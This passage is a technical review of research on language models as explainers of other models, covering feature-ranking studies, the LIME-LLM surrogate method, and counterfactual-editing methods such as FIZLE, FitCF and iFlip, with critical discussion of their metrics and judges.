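GPT-4 scored low on reoffending because the two largest coefficients were almost equal and it tended to list those two features alphabetically. The letters used to keep outside knowledge out of the ranking had therefore introduced a bias. With the unguided prompt, GPT-4 put the right feature first in 1% of reoffending cases, compared with 99% for blood donors and 100% for credit default.

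GPT-4 came closer to the established methods for the neural networks. Its prediction gap for important features was 90% to 98% of the gradient method's on all four datasets. Guidance also made its replies more reliable. Without guidance, GPT-4 gave no usable ranking for 18% of the logistic regression cases in the income data, but with guidance it always gave one.

GPT-4's lead over SHAP is less meaningful than it seems, because the "true" ranking is based on coefficients, which are the same for everyone. SHAP roughly multiplies each coefficient by the distance between a person's value and a baseline, so an applicant whose income is close to the baseline gets an income score near zero, however large the coefficient. That score is a reasonable measure of what moved this prediction, but it counts as wrong on this test. The prediction gaps have a similar bias, because adding equal noise to every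 feature measures how sensitive the output is, as gradients do.

The third prompt, which teaches by example, has a related weakness. With four worked examples from LIME, GPT-4 reached a rank agreement over all the features of 0.98 for blood donors and 0.96 for reoffending. But LIME's ranking for a logistic regression is almost the same for every case, so copying an example would have scored nearly as well. When the examples came from SHAP, GPT-4's agreement with the coefficients was low, as was SHAP's own, but that doesn't establish that GPT-4 had learned to reproduce SHAP's rankings.

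The fairest comparison is with LIME when it is also limited to 16 altered copies. The first version of the paper, *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (2023), reported that the language models did better than this restricted LIME on the neural networks, but the later version describes the two as similar. The later version also drops a fourth prompt, which asked the language model to predict the output before ranking the features. It adds a larger neural network, a newer GPT-4 and more datasets, including three of customer and film reviews.

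The first version highlighted that language models identified the most important feature 72% of the time. Rank agreement fell to 0.45 for the top two features and 0.38 for the top four. LIME improves as it gets more altered copies, but the language models' rankings got worse as the prompt grew to 64 examples, partly because they returned fewer usable answers. These results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reading tables of numbers without a calculator, so they are a poor guide to what current models could do with the same evidence.

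### One borrower and one prediction

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on real loans from the American lender LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on 39,239 loans with 24 features each. They used SHAP to produce the reference ranking of features for XGBoost. For the logistic regression, they multiplied each coefficient by the borrower's value for that feature, so this ranking could also differ between borrowers.

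In the first half of the study, the prompt contained the reference ranking and told the language model to copy it. Across 3,000 replies covering 500 borrowers, the only error was that Claude wrote "Months" instead of "Years" in a feature name. Copying a ranking is easier than writing a narrative, where language models also have to report directions and can get them wrong. The replies contained only feature names in order, and the prompt explicitly forbade reordering them using credit knowledge.

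In the second half, the language model received the borrower's 24 values, with their ordinary names, and the predicted probability of default, but not the ranking. It had no altered copies and could not query the target model. In one condition, the prompt also included two solved examples, the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk in the training data, each listed with the four most important features. The table gives the average share of the true top four features that each language model named.

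| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Without examples, none of the three language models named all four features correctly for any borrower. Even with examples, GPT-4-turbo did so for only 13 of 500 borrowers with the logistic regression and 3 of 500 with XGBoost.

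Examples raised every figure in the table, but they helped less with XGBoost and did not always improve the order of the features. Geng and colleagues asked for all 24 features in order, but Gemini never returned a complete ranking. With examples, the share of the top five features that Claude placed in its own top five rose from 21% to 54% for the logistic regression and from 24% to 32% for XGBoost. Over XGBoost's top ten, Claude's agreement with SHAP on the order of the shared features fell from a Kendall's tau of 0.26 to 0.18.

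The number of features requested also affected the answers. Without examples, GPT-4-turbo found 20% of the logistic regression's top four features when asked for four, but 39% of its top five when asked for all 24. Chance explains only a small part of that difference, since random guessing would find 17% in the first case and 21% in the second. The target model and the borrowers were the same, so GPT-4-turbo's choice of important features evidently depended on how the question was worded.

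### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in several ways, and neither varied the possible causes separately. Even so, the difference in evidence is the best explanation, because a single prediction isn't enough to determine which features mattered. Suppose two banks' models both give an applicant a default risk of 0.62, but one relies mostly on debt and the other on the missed payment. A language model that sees only the application and the 0.62 gets the same prompt in both cases, so its answer must be wrong for at least one bank, however capable the language model is.

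Access to more outputs helps a language model, and choosing the inputs helps it further. Geng, Arumugam and Chen (2025, *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*) asked language models to identify unknown functions from their behaviour. The models did better when they could choose inputs to test than when they only read a fixed set of results. Giving one model's tests and results to another did not transfer all of this benefit, so part of it came from designing the tests.

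*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) gave a language model a calculator and let it query medical prediction models. In a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls, it built a surrogate of each model, a simpler description that imitates the model's predictions. Its surrogates were more faithful than a comparison analyst's for 28 of 32 models. On average, they reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 95.9% for the analyst's. Imitating a model is a broader task than ranking the features behind one prediction, but the result is good evidence that language models can analyse at least some black boxes.

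Meaningful feature names probably made the LendingClub task harder. The prompt cast the language model as an expert in credit risk and gave it names such as "Debt to Income Ratio", which encourage it to answer from general knowledge. Claude and Gemini scored 6% and 7% on the logistic regression, well below chance, so they were consistently choosing the wrong features. In one of the study's reference rankings, the borrower's highest and lowest FICO scores (American credit ratings) take the first two places, while debt-to-income ratio comes 11th and the interest rate 17th. Geng, Arumugam and Chen saw a similar failure in their experiments, where language models made false assumptions about the unknown function.

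Removing the feature names would not have solved the problem, because one case, one output and columns labelled A to X would have left the language model with nothing to reason from. General knowledge can also be useful, as it was when Kim and colleagues asked only for the direction of a target model's response. It is easier to tell that more debt raises risk than to tell whether debt outranks 23 other features in one particular model.

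Several of those features are also near-duplicates. The highest and lowest FICO scores were four points apart in every example printed in the study, and the interest rate depends heavily on the loan's grade. A model can rely on either feature in such a pair and make almost the same predictions, so no one can tell from common sense which one it used.

Geng and colleagues put more emphasis on nonlinearity. In XGBoost, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, which may explain why two examples helped less there than with the logistic regression. A logistic regression applies the same coefficients to every borrower, so two solved cases provide a good deal of information about a third. But nonlinearity can't explain the low scores in general, because without examples all three language models did better on XGBoost than on the logistic regression. Geng and colleagues suggest this may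 be because XGBoost, which predicted defaults more accurately, relies on features closer to those a credit expert would expect.

Kroeger and colleagues largely avoided the issue by staying close to the original input, where most models are nearly linear. In the clinical audit, neural networks were the hardest models to imitate, although the researchers had expected tree models to be. The surrogates still reproduced 92.3% of the variation for neural networks.

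### Fluent variants and a fitted surrogate

If a language model ranks features unreliably, it can instead produce the evidence and leave the scoring to a statistical procedure. This is particularly attractive for text, because LIME makes its altered copies of a text by deleting random words, and the classifier's output on the broken sentences may have little to do with how it classifies normal text.

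Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, keep LIME's regression and replace the deletions with fluent rewriting. Take an invented review, "A dull film with superb acting", which a classifier labels positive:

| Masked word | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| dull | A film with superb acting | A short film with superb acting |
| superb | A dull film with acting | A dull film with wooden acting |

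For each explanation, LIME-LLM goes through these steps:

1. It draws up 20 different masks. A mask is a list $z_i$ with a 1 for every word to keep and a 0 for every word to replace.
2. The language model writes exactly one text $x_i$ for each mask. It must leave the kept words as they are and fill the gaps so that the sentence reads naturally.
3. For half the masks, it chooses words that should preserve the prediction, such as "short" for "dull". For the other half it tries to reverse the prediction, as with "wooden" for "superb", and the prompt forbids synonyms for important masked words.
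4. The target model classifies all 20 texts.
5. A linear surrogate is fitted to the results, and its weights *w* are the words' scores:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{20} \pi_x(x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i) - w \cdot z_i\bigr)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

The squared term penalises differences between the surrogate's output and the target model's output $f(x_i)$. The factor $\pi_x(x_i)$ is LIME's weight for closeness to the original, which here is the average of two measures, one of shared words and one of similar meaning. The last term, $\Omega(w)$, discourages extreme weights, which is necessary because a 20-word sentence has as many weights to estimate as there are texts.

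The language model doesn't identify the words that mattered, so it can't directly replace an odd result with a plausible one. But the words it writes still affect the scores. The surrogate receives only the mask, which shows that "superb" was removed but not what replaced it. Suppose the classifier gives the original review a 0.80 probability of being positive, the version with "competent acting" 0.60 and the version with "wooden acting" 0.20. Replacing "superb" then appears to lower the probability by either 0.20 or 0.60, depending on which word the language model generates.

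LIME-LLM therefore assumes that the effect of removing a word can be separated from the effect of its replacement, and that the effects of several masked words add up. These assumptions may not hold, but keeping the other words fixed makes them more reasonable than they are for LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely and may change vocabulary, syntax and tone together. Half the replacements are meant to preserve the prediction and half to reverse it, so the size of a score depends partly on that mixture.

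Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts, 50 each from datasets on film sentiment, hate speech and grammatical errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the variants, and the classifiers being explained were based on BERT, a language model from 2018. People had marked the words in each text that justified its label. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. The Integrated Gradients method needs access to the classifier's internals.

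| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score in every column, but its lead over Integrated Gradients on sentiment is small. On a second measure that puts more weight on precision, Integrated Gradients did better on sentiment and hate speech. The result also depends on which language model writes the variants. With GPT-4.1, the sentiment score fell to 0.578. LIME-LLM took under an hour for all 150 texts because a single request produced all 20 variants. LLiMe took 11 hours and failed on 86% of the hate-speech texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

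The 135% improvement over LIME that Mihaila and colleagues report on grammar is doubtful. They argue that broken sentences give LIME no signal there, but a method with no signal should score about 0.5. LIME scored 0.255, which means it systematically ranked the marked words below the unmarked ones. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, higher than LIME-LLM's score. The cause might be how the comparison treats positive and negative scores, in which case the improvement would be weak evidence of the variants' quality.

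A more basic problem is that the human markings show why a text deserves its label, but the classifier may have used something else. If it had learned that the word "film" signals a good review, a faithful explanation would highlight "film" and score lower. The design also favours human-like answers, because the masks for reversing a prediction prioritise words expected to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and the researchers tuned the prompts on texts with marked words. These scores therefore measure plausibility. Mihaila and colleagues did not test faithfulness by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how much the prediction changed, as Kroeger and colleagues had done for their review classifiers. In that earlier test, removing GPT-4's top words from film reviews moved the prediction by 0.33, compared with 0.49 for LIME's top words and 0.29 for random words.

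## How does a language model write a counterfactual that changes the prediction?

A language model edits the text to try to change the target model's prediction, and a program runs the target model on the edited text to check whether the prediction changed. The first attempt often fails. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to change the topic that a BERT classifier assigned to news articles. Two methods that allow a single attempt succeeded for 42% and 53% of the articles. Their method, iFlip, returns each failure to the language model for up to five more attempts, and its best version succeeded for 97.5%. Checking and retrying seem to account for much of that gain. Telling the language model which words mattered to the prediction, which several methods rely on, has helped less.

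### Three aims that conflict

A classifier that sorts news into world, sport, business and science/technology might label the invented headline "Chipmaker unveils faster processor for laptops" as science/technology. A counterfactual must change that label to another topic, such as business. It should alter as little of the headline as possible, so that a reader can see what made the difference, and it should still read like a headline.

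These aims conflict. "Chipmaker unveils cheaper processor for laptops" changes only one word, but the classifier will probably still choose science/technology. It would almost certainly label "Central bank raises interest rates" as business, but that headline is about a different story, so it doesn't explain why the classifier chose science/technology for the original.

Researchers measure the first aim, validity, with the flip rate. With $x_i$ as one of $N$ original texts, $x_i'$ as its edited version and $f$ as the label that the target model predicts,

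$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of texts whose label changes, } f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')}{N}$$

Some definitions are stricter. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) requires the target model to predict a specific new label with confidence above a set threshold, which excludes edits that barely cross the decision boundary.

For the size of the change, the usual measure is the Levenshtein distance $d$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the original makes long and short texts comparable:

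$$\text{edit distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d(x_i, x_i')}{|x_i|}$$

Replacing "faster" with "cheaper" changes one word in six, a distance of 0.17. Other studies compare meanings. They convert each text into a list of numbers, its embedding $e(x)$, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(x')\rVert}$$

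For fluency, most studies use perplexity, which they usually compute with the old GPT-2 from the probability of each word $w_t$ given the words before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Low perplexity means that text is predictable, which doesn't necessarily make it good. In the news data that Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) used for *FITCF*, the original articles had an average perplexity of 96, while one method's rewrites averaged 53. The rewrites were blander than the originals, and a minimal edit should not make a text that much more predictable.

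A high flip rate means little without other measures, such as how similar the rewrites are to the originals. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, found that an older editor called Polyjuice changed the prediction for 97% of film reviews. Its rewrites had a similarity of only 0.25 to the originals, so it had mostly replaced the reviews.

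### Editors before prompting

Polyjuice and MiCE come from a generation of tools that needed special training. Polyjuice's developers fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of sentences, each labelled with a type of edit such as negation, so that a user could request that type. Polyjuice generates its edits without using the target model. MiCE uses the classifier's gradients to find the words that matter to the prediction, masks them, and fills the gaps with a language model fine-tuned for the task, according to *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025).

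A third approach, retrieve-then-edit, draws on existing text. The CORE system (2022) trains a retriever on counterfactuals written by people. Given a new input, the retriever searches a large unlabelled collection for passages that could supply the contrast, and GPT-3 edits the input using them as a guide. For the chipmaker headline, the retriever might find a sentence about a chipmaker's profits. The retrieved passages give the language model more varied material, but CORE uses no information from the classifier either.

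MiCE remains hard to beat at changing predictions. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it changed the prediction for every film review. However, it requires fine-tuning and access to the classifier's gradients, and its prose is clumsier. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a similar trade-off. Methods that substitute words under the classifier's guidance reliably change predictions, while those based on language models produce text that reads well but often leaves the prediction unchanged.

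### Naming the words to change

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed FIZLE, a method that needs no training or examples. Its guided version has two steps. The user first gives the language model a text and the classifier's label, and asks which words caused that label. The user then asks it to change as few of those words as possible so that the label becomes a different one, such as "business". In the "naive" version, the user skips the first step and asks for the edit directly.

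With the word list, edits were smaller but changed fewer predictions. When GPT-4o edited news articles, the guided version changed 62.5% of the predictions made by a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The naive version changed 90.1%, but its edits were nearly three times as large. *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (2023), an earlier paper from the same team, adds a step in which the language model names broader hidden features, such as tone, before finding the words connected with them.

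In all these versions, the language model guesses the important words without seeing how the classifier responds to any input. When Wang, Feldhus and colleagues ran FIZLE with Llama 3 8B on AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, the model listed at least one "important word" that was not in the text for 64.5% of the articles.

ZeroCF addresses this problem by taking the words from an attribution method. A BERT classifier predicts the topic, then LIME, SHAP or one of two gradient-based methods scores how much each word contributed to the prediction. The prompt includes the top-scoring words, which are at least certain to be in the text.

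ZeroCF gives the language model no example of a successful edit, so the same team added some in FitCF. Writing examples by hand is slow, and FitCF builds its own:

1. It groups the texts in the dataset by meaning and picks those nearest the centre of each group, for variety.
2. ZeroCF writes a counterfactual for each one.
3. BERT classifies the results, and FitCF discards any that did not change BERT's prediction.
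4. The surviving pairs go into the prompt as examples (ten for news and eight for film reviews), together with the important words of the new text.

The table gives flip rates for news articles. The ranges cover the four attribution methods.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 93.5% | 49.0% | 21.5% |
| ZeroCF | 93.5–98.0% | 51.0–68.0% | 16.7–25.0% |
| FitCF | 94.0–96.0% | 56.0–62.0% | 39.0–77.0% |

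ZeroCF has a higher top flip rate than FitCF with two of the three models, so the flip rates don't support Wang, Feldhus and colleagues' conclusion that FitCF beats ZeroCF in every setting. FitCF's clear gain is with the largest model, where it reaches 77%, but with an edit distance of 0.99, meaning almost as many edits as the original had words. Its other three results for that model lie between 39% and 45%, with distances of about 0.34. On short film reviews, FIZLE already scored between 87% and 96%, which left little room for improvement.

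The team also removed FitCF's parts one at a time, using Qwen2.5 72B, and found that the examples evidently raised the flip rate more than the list of important words did. Cutting the number of examples from ten to five reduced the flip rate on news to between 13.5% and 18%. Leaving out either the important words or the check on the examples lowered the flip rate by five points or less with three of the attribution methods, but by far more with the plain gradient method, which had produced the 77%.

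Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar result with Classifier-Guided Generation (CGG), which gives the language model one example pair and the quarter of the words with the highest attribution scores. In the SNLI dataset, the classifier must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, the language models changed 70% to 75% of the listed words, compared with 40% or less when they weren't given the list, but the flip rate fell.

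One plausible reason is that language models sometimes deleted the important words or replaced them with synonyms. The other is that the words supporting the present label are not necessarily the ones that would change it. In the chipmaker headline, "processor" may have the highest score, but replacing it with "chip" does not change the label, while adding "as profits soar" might, even with "processor" still in place.

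### Trying again until the prediction changes

The more effective idea in the same study is simpler. Classifier-Guided Validation (CGV) asks the language model for several candidates $\hat{x}_i$, runs the target model on all of them, and keeps the one closest to the original among those that get the desired label $y'$:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\hat{x}_i :\, f(\hat{x}_i) = y'} d(\hat{x}_i, x)$$

Nguyen and colleagues used five candidates for each film review and ten for each SNLI pair. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B and BERT classifiers, with the distance as a count of edits:

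| Method | Film reviews: flips | Film reviews: distance | SNLI: flips | SNLI: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 85% | 5.6 |
| One plain prompt | 93% | 46.2 | 45% | 5.3 |
| Important words (CGG) | 94% | 45.4 | 40% | 4.4 |
| Best of several (CGV) | 99% | 34.6 | 84% | 3.7 |
| Both | 100% | 32.7 | 73% | 3.3 |

CGV nearly doubled the flip rate on SNLI, and it also made the edits smaller because it could choose among successes. Adding the important words then lowered the flip rate. If each of ten attempts had an independent 45% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99.7% of the pairs. The actual figure was 84%, so failures cluster on difficult inputs, where retrying doesn't help much.

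iFlip tries to make each new attempt better informed. The generator $G$ writes a first candidate $\tilde{x}_0$, and the target model classifies it. If the prediction is the desired one, the process stops. Otherwise the generator receives the original $x$, its last attempt, the old and new labels, and some feedback $f_k$:

$$\tilde{x}_k \leftarrow G(x, \tilde{x}_{k-1}, y, \tilde{y}, f_k)$$

The feedback can take three forms. Confidence feedback gives the probability that the target model assigns to its current prediction. Attribution feedback lists the highest-scoring words. In verbal feedback, the language model criticises its own attempt and suggests what to change. A combined version uses all three and selects the words with SHAP.

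With invented probabilities, the chipmaker headline might go through the loop like this:

| Attempt | Headline | Target model's prediction | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Chipmaker unveils faster processor for laptops | Science/technology, 0.94 | – |
| First | Chipmaker unveils cheaper processor for laptops | Science/technology, 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Second | Chipmaker reports faster growth for laptops | Science/technology, 0.55 | 0.33 |
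| Third | Chipmaker reports faster growth in profits | Business, 0.91 | 0.67 |

After the first attempt, confidence feedback would report the 0.88, which shows that the edit had little effect. Attribution feedback would list words such as "processor" and "laptops". In verbal feedback, the language model might point out that the headline is still about a product and suggest writing about the company's results. This advice is a guess, since the target model supplies only predictions and probabilities.

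The loop stops at the third attempt without testing whether all four word changes were necessary. Restoring "unveils" might have left the prediction at business. The result shows that the four changes together were enough to change the prediction, but it doesn't show what caused the original prediction.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus compared iFlip with FIZLE's naive version, with CGG, and with Causal What-Ifs, in which a language model revises its own attempts without outside feedback. These flip rates are for counterfactuals that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to change BERT's predictions. In SNLI, Llama edits either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis).

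| Method | Film reviews | News | SNLI premise | SNLI hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 88.7% | 52.6% | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| FIZLE | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 63.6% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| iFlip, confidence | 99.6% | 89.0% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| iFlip, SHAP words | 99.6% | 86.0% | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| iFlip, verbal | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% | 68.0% |
| iFlip, combined | 100% | 97.5% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

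Across all experiments, the researchers report that iFlip produced 79% more flips than the other methods, with a 5% loss of similarity. On news, where iFlip gained most, the loss was much greater. FIZLE's rewrites had a similarity of 0.71 to the originals, compared with 0.53 for verbal feedback and 0.46 for the combined version. Many of the extra flips came from articles that had changed substantially. The researchers found that similarity fell faster after the fourth round, and they suggest stopping after three or four rounds if staying close to the original matters.

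### What the feedback contributes

iFlip has more attempts than FIZLE or CGG, so the comparison above can't show whether its feedback is any use. The ablations can. With the smaller OLMo2 7B as generator, Wang, Wang and Feldhus ran the loop with no feedback, with words chosen at random, and with the words that SHAP ranked lowest. The last column is the simple average of the other four.

| Feedback | Film reviews | News | SNLI premise | SNLI hypothesis | Average |
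|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one attempt | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Least important words (SHAP) | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Most important words (SHAP) | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| Confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
| Verbal | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |

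Retrying without feedback accounts for most of the improvement over FIZLE. Feedback adds a few points, and random words worked as well as feedback as SHAP's most important ones. Averaged over the four attribution methods, important words beat unimportant ones by about one percentage point. The researchers call this advantage consistent, but unimportant words did slightly better for SHAP and LIME. A stronger argument for important words is that they led to edits about 11% smaller. Any list of words may help mainly by pushing the language model to try something different.

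Some of the gain also comes from the first prompt. On film reviews, OLMo2 needed an average of 0.13 extra rounds before it succeeded, so at least 87% of its successes came at the first attempt. FIZLE, which makes only one attempt, succeeded on 58.5% of the reviews with the same model. The loop matters more for SNLI premises, where the first attempt flipped fewer than 30% of the predictions.

Stopping at the first success is the simplest part of iFlip and one of the most important. When the loop kept running after a success, later edits often undid it. With confidence feedback, the flip rate fell from 96% to 68% on film reviews and from 78% to 51% on news.

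Three people also rated the results for ten news items on a scale of 1 to 6. iFlip with verbal feedback averaged 5.1 for how completely the counterfactual explained the decision, compared with 3.3 for FIZLE and 2.8 for CGG. It had similar leads on satisfaction and on how realistic the change was. With so few raters and items, this is weak evidence about readers in general. The ratings also measure only plausibility, since nobody tested whether the participants could predict the classifier's output any better afterwards.

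### A target model that defies common sense

In most of these experiments, the classifier being explained is usually right, so a language model can flip the prediction by rewriting the text to make a different label correct, without knowing anything about the classifier. This was especially easy in FIZLE's tests, which included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues removed that advantage by training a film-review classifier on reversed labels, so that it learned to classify good reviews as negative and bad ones as positive. It labelled 17% of ordinary test reviews correctly. To change its prediction for a glowing review from negative to positive, a language model has to make the review worse. The researchers prompted the language models to adapt to the reversed labels.

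The language models often failed to change the target model's prediction. With important words in the prompt (CGG), Llama 3.1's flip rate was 28%, compared with 94% for an accurate classifier, and GPT-4o-mini's was 38%, compared with 97%. CGV's flip rates were much higher, at 76% and 79% respectively, because it used the target model to filter out edits that only made sense under the usual labels.

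Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the language models rely on their own knowledge and are not faithful to the classifier. That is a fair account of how the models choose their edits, but a counterfactual that passes the check is still true, because the edit did change the classifier's prediction. However, if a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the word "film", a language model that edits only opinions will produce many valid counterfactuals without revealing the shortcut. A set of counterfactuals can therefore make an odd classifier look more sensible than it is.

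### Who decides whether the label changed

FitCF and iFlip use different models to measure flip rates. iFlip's figures come from the target model. FitCF uses BERT to find the important words and check the examples, but the language model that wrote the final counterfactual also classifies it. FitCF's 94% to 96% with Llama 3 8B is therefore the rate at which Llama assigned its own rewrites to a new topic, and BERT might have classified them differently.

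| Judge | What a flip establishes |
|---|---|
| The target model | The edit changes the prediction that needs explaining |
| Another classifier | The edit also works on a model with different training |
| The language model that wrote the edit | The writer regards its own text as belonging to another class |
| People | The correct label has changed |

Only the first kind of flip is direct evidence for explaining a prediction. The third is enough only when a language model is explaining its own decision, because the same model then writes the counterfactual and makes the prediction being explained.

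The flip rate can depend heavily on which model judges the counterfactuals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a flip rate of 47.5% for guided FIZLE with Llama 3 8B on news, using DistilBERT as both target and judge. In the FitCF study, where Llama judged its own counterfactuals, the same method and generator had a flip rate of 93.5%. The two teams generated their texts separately, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

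It also makes FitCF's results for different language models hard to compare. The largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, had the lowest flip rates on news, and Wang, Feldhus and colleagues suggest that its better grasp of context makes it less prone to flipping labels. If so, its low flip rates may come from how it labels counterfactuals rather than how well it writes them.

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared judges directly. Five language models wrote counterfactuals using two methods, one of them FIZLE, and 15 models judged them. Ninety people also labelled samples of 45 counterfactuals for each generator and dataset. The study tested whether the correct label changed, which matters to developers who want to add the counterfactuals to a classifier's training data.

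People judged that 80% of the news rewrites Qwen2.5 7B produced with FIZLE had changed topic. Qwen itself classified about 60% as changed, and a BERT classifier trained on the same dataset about 35%. On film sentences, both models counted too many flips, about 85% compared with 62% by people. Judges from a different model family that had no training on the dataset matched people's labels most often. Classifiers trained on the dataset matched them poorly, although they were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. Even the best judge differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points, and people did not always agree with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

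The trained BERT can still be used to test explanations. If BERT is the target model, its prediction is what needs explaining, even where people disagree with it. A rewrite that changes BERT's prediction while every reader still sees the same topic is a useful finding about BERT.

A method that succeeds on one target model may not succeed as well on another. Wang, Wang and Feldhus took counterfactuals that Llama 3.3 70B had written for BERT and tested them on RoBERTa, a closely related classifier. On news, the success rate of iFlip with verbal feedback fell from 90% to 78%. On SNLI premises, iFlip had led FIZLE by 57% to 40% on BERT, but FIZLE led by 76% to 62% on RoBERTa. FIZLE still led slightly when iFlip ran its whole loop against RoBERTa, so iFlip's advantage on SNLI may be specific to one classifier.

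### Tables and prompts

For tables of data, an optimiser usually finds the counterfactual, with a search like the one Wachter and colleagues described. Distances between numbers are easy to compute, and a program can run the target model on many values. For the invented loan applicant, whose debts are 48% of income, the optimiser could lower that ratio step by step until the score drops below 0.5, perhaps at 38%. It could also hold fixed anything the applicant can't change, such as last year's missed payment. A language model given only the form and the word "refused" might well suggest less debt, but it couldn't determine that 38% is low enough and 40% is not. It is more useful afterwards, for putting the optimiser's result into words.

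*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) extends counterfactual explanations to the output of language models. Unlike a loan model, a model that writes stories or news articles makes no single decision that a counterfactual could reverse, and it produces a different text each time it is given the same prompt.

Their solution is to add a classifier that scores each output for some property, such as negative sentiment or toxicity, and to run the prompt many times. If $g_j(P)$ is the output of run *j* for prompt *P*, and $C$ is the classifier's score, one possible summary is the average over *m* runs:

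$$s(P) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} C\bigl(g_j(P)\bigr)$$

The user sets a threshold τ. An explanation is a set of words or sentences *E* whose removal brings $s(P \setminus E)$ below τ, where removing only part of *E* would not be enough. Goethals and colleagues use the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs, GPT-2's stories were negative on average. Without "horrible", the average became positive, although many stories were still negative. Someone who wanted almost no negative stories would need a different threshold and might find no explanation that meets it.

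Here a program, not a language model, makes the edits. It replaces each word with underscores in turn, reruns the prompt, and records every word whose removal is enough to change the prediction. It then tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, until it has found five explanations or 60 seconds have passed.

In one case study, Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller OLMo 2 1B turned headlines into news articles, and a classifier labeled the articles' political leaning. The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" led to right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs with each model. With OLMo, replacing "Trump" with underscores reduced this to 0 of 10, as one would expect, but replacing "to" also reduced it to 1 of 10, which doesn't make sense. The underscores may have changed what the model wrote, and a comparison with harmless masks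 would help rule that out.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the method finds words that affect OLMo's output. It used 100 new headlines containing many of the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their use in the prompts. OLMo's articles were right-leaning 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for random ones. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%.

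The other case studies are less convincing. In the sentiment study, paraphrasing the sentences that the explanations identified lowered the average negative score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31.

In the toxicity study, chance is a bigger problem. One prompt led to toxic text in 6 of 100 runs with OLMo, and any word that brought the count below 5 qualified as an explanation. If the true rate was 6%, a word with no effect would still qualify about 28% of the time. The five words reported for that prompt reduced the count to 0 or 1, which is less likely to be chance, but the program also picks the lowest scores from many tries. Repeating the runs for each reported word would show which effects replicate.

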